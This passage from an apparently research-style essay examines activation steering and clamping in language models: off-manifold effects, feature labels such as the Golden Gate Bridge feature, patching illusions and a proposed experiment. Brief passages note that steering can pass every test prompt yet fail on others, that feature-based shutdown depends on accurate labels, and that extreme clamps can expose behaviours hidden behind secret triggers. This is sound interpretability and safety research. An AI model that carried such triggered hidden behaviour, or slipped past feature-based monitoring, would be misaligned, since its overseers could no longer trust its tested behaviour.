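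*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a language model that may correct itself when steered. Some of its layers turn the activation into a sparse code and pass on only the strongest entries, so they can discard whatever else the steering introduced. In the same kind of steering test, its fluency fell more slowly with strength than an ordinary model's. Its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model, though both are low in absolute terms. Because this result required training a different model, the bottlenecks might also have helped in other ways, such as by giving the model cleaner features.

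The experiments with curved paths provide weaker support, because both Wurgaft and colleagues and *The Shape of Beliefs* tested only whether the predictions matched natural ones, not whether a long text stayed readable. FLAS is evidence on the other side, because it keeps text fluent without using any measure of naturalness. Its trained movements may stay close to natural activations anyway, but training on good answers can explain its good answers without that assumption.

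### What an extreme clamp says about the feature

Even when a clamp produces good text, it may reveal little about what the feature normally does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to the label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" for this reason. It argues that the label fits only when the feature is very active. The post's author estimated by eye from Anthropic's graph that this is less than 10% of the times the feature is active. In a typical case, the text has nothing to do with the bridge.

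If a feature is usually active at a tenth of its maximum, clamping it to ten times its maximum makes it a hundred times stronger than usual. Golden Gate Claude shows what happens when a feature is clamped that high, but not what the model uses the feature for at low strength.

A commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing weak ones does less harm to the model's predictions. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens. Eight are about the bridge and have a strength of 10, while the other 92 are about something else and have a strength of 0.5. Only 8% of the activations fit the label, but they provide 63% of the total strength. The commenter added that weak activations may have a function in combination with other features. Together, these points make the label less arbitrary than the 10% figure suggests, though still incomplete.

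How accurate a feature's label needs to be depends on how the label will be used. Making the model talk about the bridge requires knowing only what a strong clamp does, but someone who wants to shut a model down whenever its "code error" feature becomes active also needs to know what else activates that feature. The post suggests testing the bridge label without an intervention, by searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature responds.

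Labels based on inputs can fail in the opposite way, by leaving out what a unit does to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the name "John" in answers about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. A clamp can reveal such effects, provided it works through the pathways the model normally uses.

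### Pathways that ordinary text never uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an intervention can appear to find a feature that the model doesn't use. Their example is a tiny network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units with values

$$(x,\; 0,\; x),$$

and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always zero, and only the third carries the number.

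Activation patching replaces part of one run's activation with the same part from another run. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1.

| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if its input were 5. The second patch works only because it moves a difference in the useless first unit into the dormant second unit. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the second patch's direction represents the number.

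The value along the patched direction comes from a real run, so it stays within its natural range, and capping the feature's value would not prevent this problem. Both patches leave the manifold, since no input produces either (1, 0, 5) or (3, 2, 1), but only patching the third unit uses the network's normal pathway.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should fill in the missing name, Mary. They searched for a direction that stores the order of the names, then patched between sentences with the names swapped to make the model answer John. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared, where 100% means it has no preference on average.

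| Patched part | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer didn't help, but patching one direction in it did. Most of that effect vanished after the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. That part shouldn't affect the layer's output, so they concluded that the patch had worked through a dormant pathway. The direction they patched in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they argue that patches there are less likely to mislead in this way. Clamps also act on the residual stream, so the same may hold for them, but a strong clamp, unlike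 a patch, doesn't use values from real runs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers captures hardly anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their softer measure by arguing that several parts of a network often share a signal, so one part can matter even if it can't flip the answer by itself.

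The reply also argues that the test for illusions rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the genuine direction as an illusion. But the output is 5 again if the shortened vector is scaled to length one, as patching along a direction requires. The spurious direction also gives 5, since the network's single output depends on only one direction. The tiny network is too simple for this test to separate the two. The reply's broader point still holds, because a genuine representation may include parts that the next layer ignores.

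Grant and colleagues give an example closer to steering, in which adding a difference of means changes a small circuit's answer from B to A. The circuit has two natural activations for each class and three hidden units, and it answers A if any of the units is active. After steering, one of the B activations turns on a unit that no natural activation turns on. When they moved the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, the effect disappeared. They take this to confirm that the steering had worked by moving the activation outside the natural distribution.

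The confirmation is less clear than it seems. The nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural A activations, which the circuit doesn't classify as A. The same correction also undoes the steering of the other B activation, where the steering had turned on a unit that class A normally uses. So the effect could disappear because averaging produced a bad activation. A correction that returned a natural A activation would be a fairer test.

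They also warn about dormant changes, which affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the steered activation gives the intended answer until a separate context signal rises above 0.75, when the answer switches to a third class. Without steering, a signal of that size wouldn't cause the switch. A clamp could therefore look safe on every prompt in a test set and fail on others, so fluent answers don't prove that the model's internal computation is normal.

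### When off-manifold steering is still useful

These objections concern explanation more than control. A clamp that reliably makes a model refuse dangerous requests is useful even if it works through a pathway that ordinary text never activates. The user needs to test it on a wide range of prompts, but doesn't need to know how the model normally refuses. The critic who raised the Golden Gate objection accepts this and imagines holding a feature for human flourishing at ten times its maximum.

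Unnatural activations can also help reveal hidden behaviours. If a behaviour appears only in response to a secret trigger, a search confined to ordinary activations could miss it. Producing the behaviour with an extreme clamp shows that the network is capable of it, but not that any real prompt would elicit it.

Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production. They still value it for checking feature labels, because a feature that makes the model write about baseball must have some causal connection with baseball. That inference is reasonable if the effect appears at moderate strength and in many contexts, but weaker if the feature works only at strengths just below the point where the text breaks down.

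### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing studies usually change distance from the data manifold, concept strength and direction together. A better experiment would vary them separately in one model, with the same prompts. The researchers would first estimate the manifold from activations alone. They would then make several comparisons, each holding fixed a factor that could explain the damage instead.

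| Comparison | If distance from the manifold causes the damage | If the rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output features, equally far from the manifold | Equal damage | Output features do less (wrong feature) |
| Trained and untrained vectors, equally far from the manifold | Equal damage | Trained vectors do less (nonlinearity) |
| Prompted and clamped activations, with the concept equally strong | Clamped text is worse | Equal damage (overwhelming concept) |
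| Equally long pushes along directions of large and small natural variation | More damage where variation is small | Equal damage (shrinkage from normalisation) |

The corrections also need a control. A generative model moves each steered activation, so the researchers should also try moving it the same distance in a random direction and adjust both versions to the same concept score. If only the generative correction improves the text, the benefit comes from making the activation more natural, not just from disturbing the steering.

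The experiment should measure accuracy on factual questions unrelated to the concept as well as fluency, since a model can write fluently about Beijing when asked about Alabama. It should also measure the model's predictions on fixed text, where its own mistakes can't accumulate, and on text it writes freely. The difference would show how much of the breakdown comes from the model building on its own mistakes.

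Lee and Heimersheim's GPT-2 experiment comes closest to the last comparison in the table, but they measured how much the model's predictions changed, not how much worse the text became. An easy first step would be to repeat their experiment, pushing the activations further and testing the quality of the text.

The hardest part of the experiment would be measuring distance from the manifold. Nearest-neighbour distance and similar measures did worse than chance on one of Liu and Chen's tasks, so two activations that appear equally far away may not be. Researchers could repeat the comparisons with several measures, including the loss of a diffusion model trained on natural activations. If the results changed with the measure, the experiment would not yet have tested the manifold explanation.
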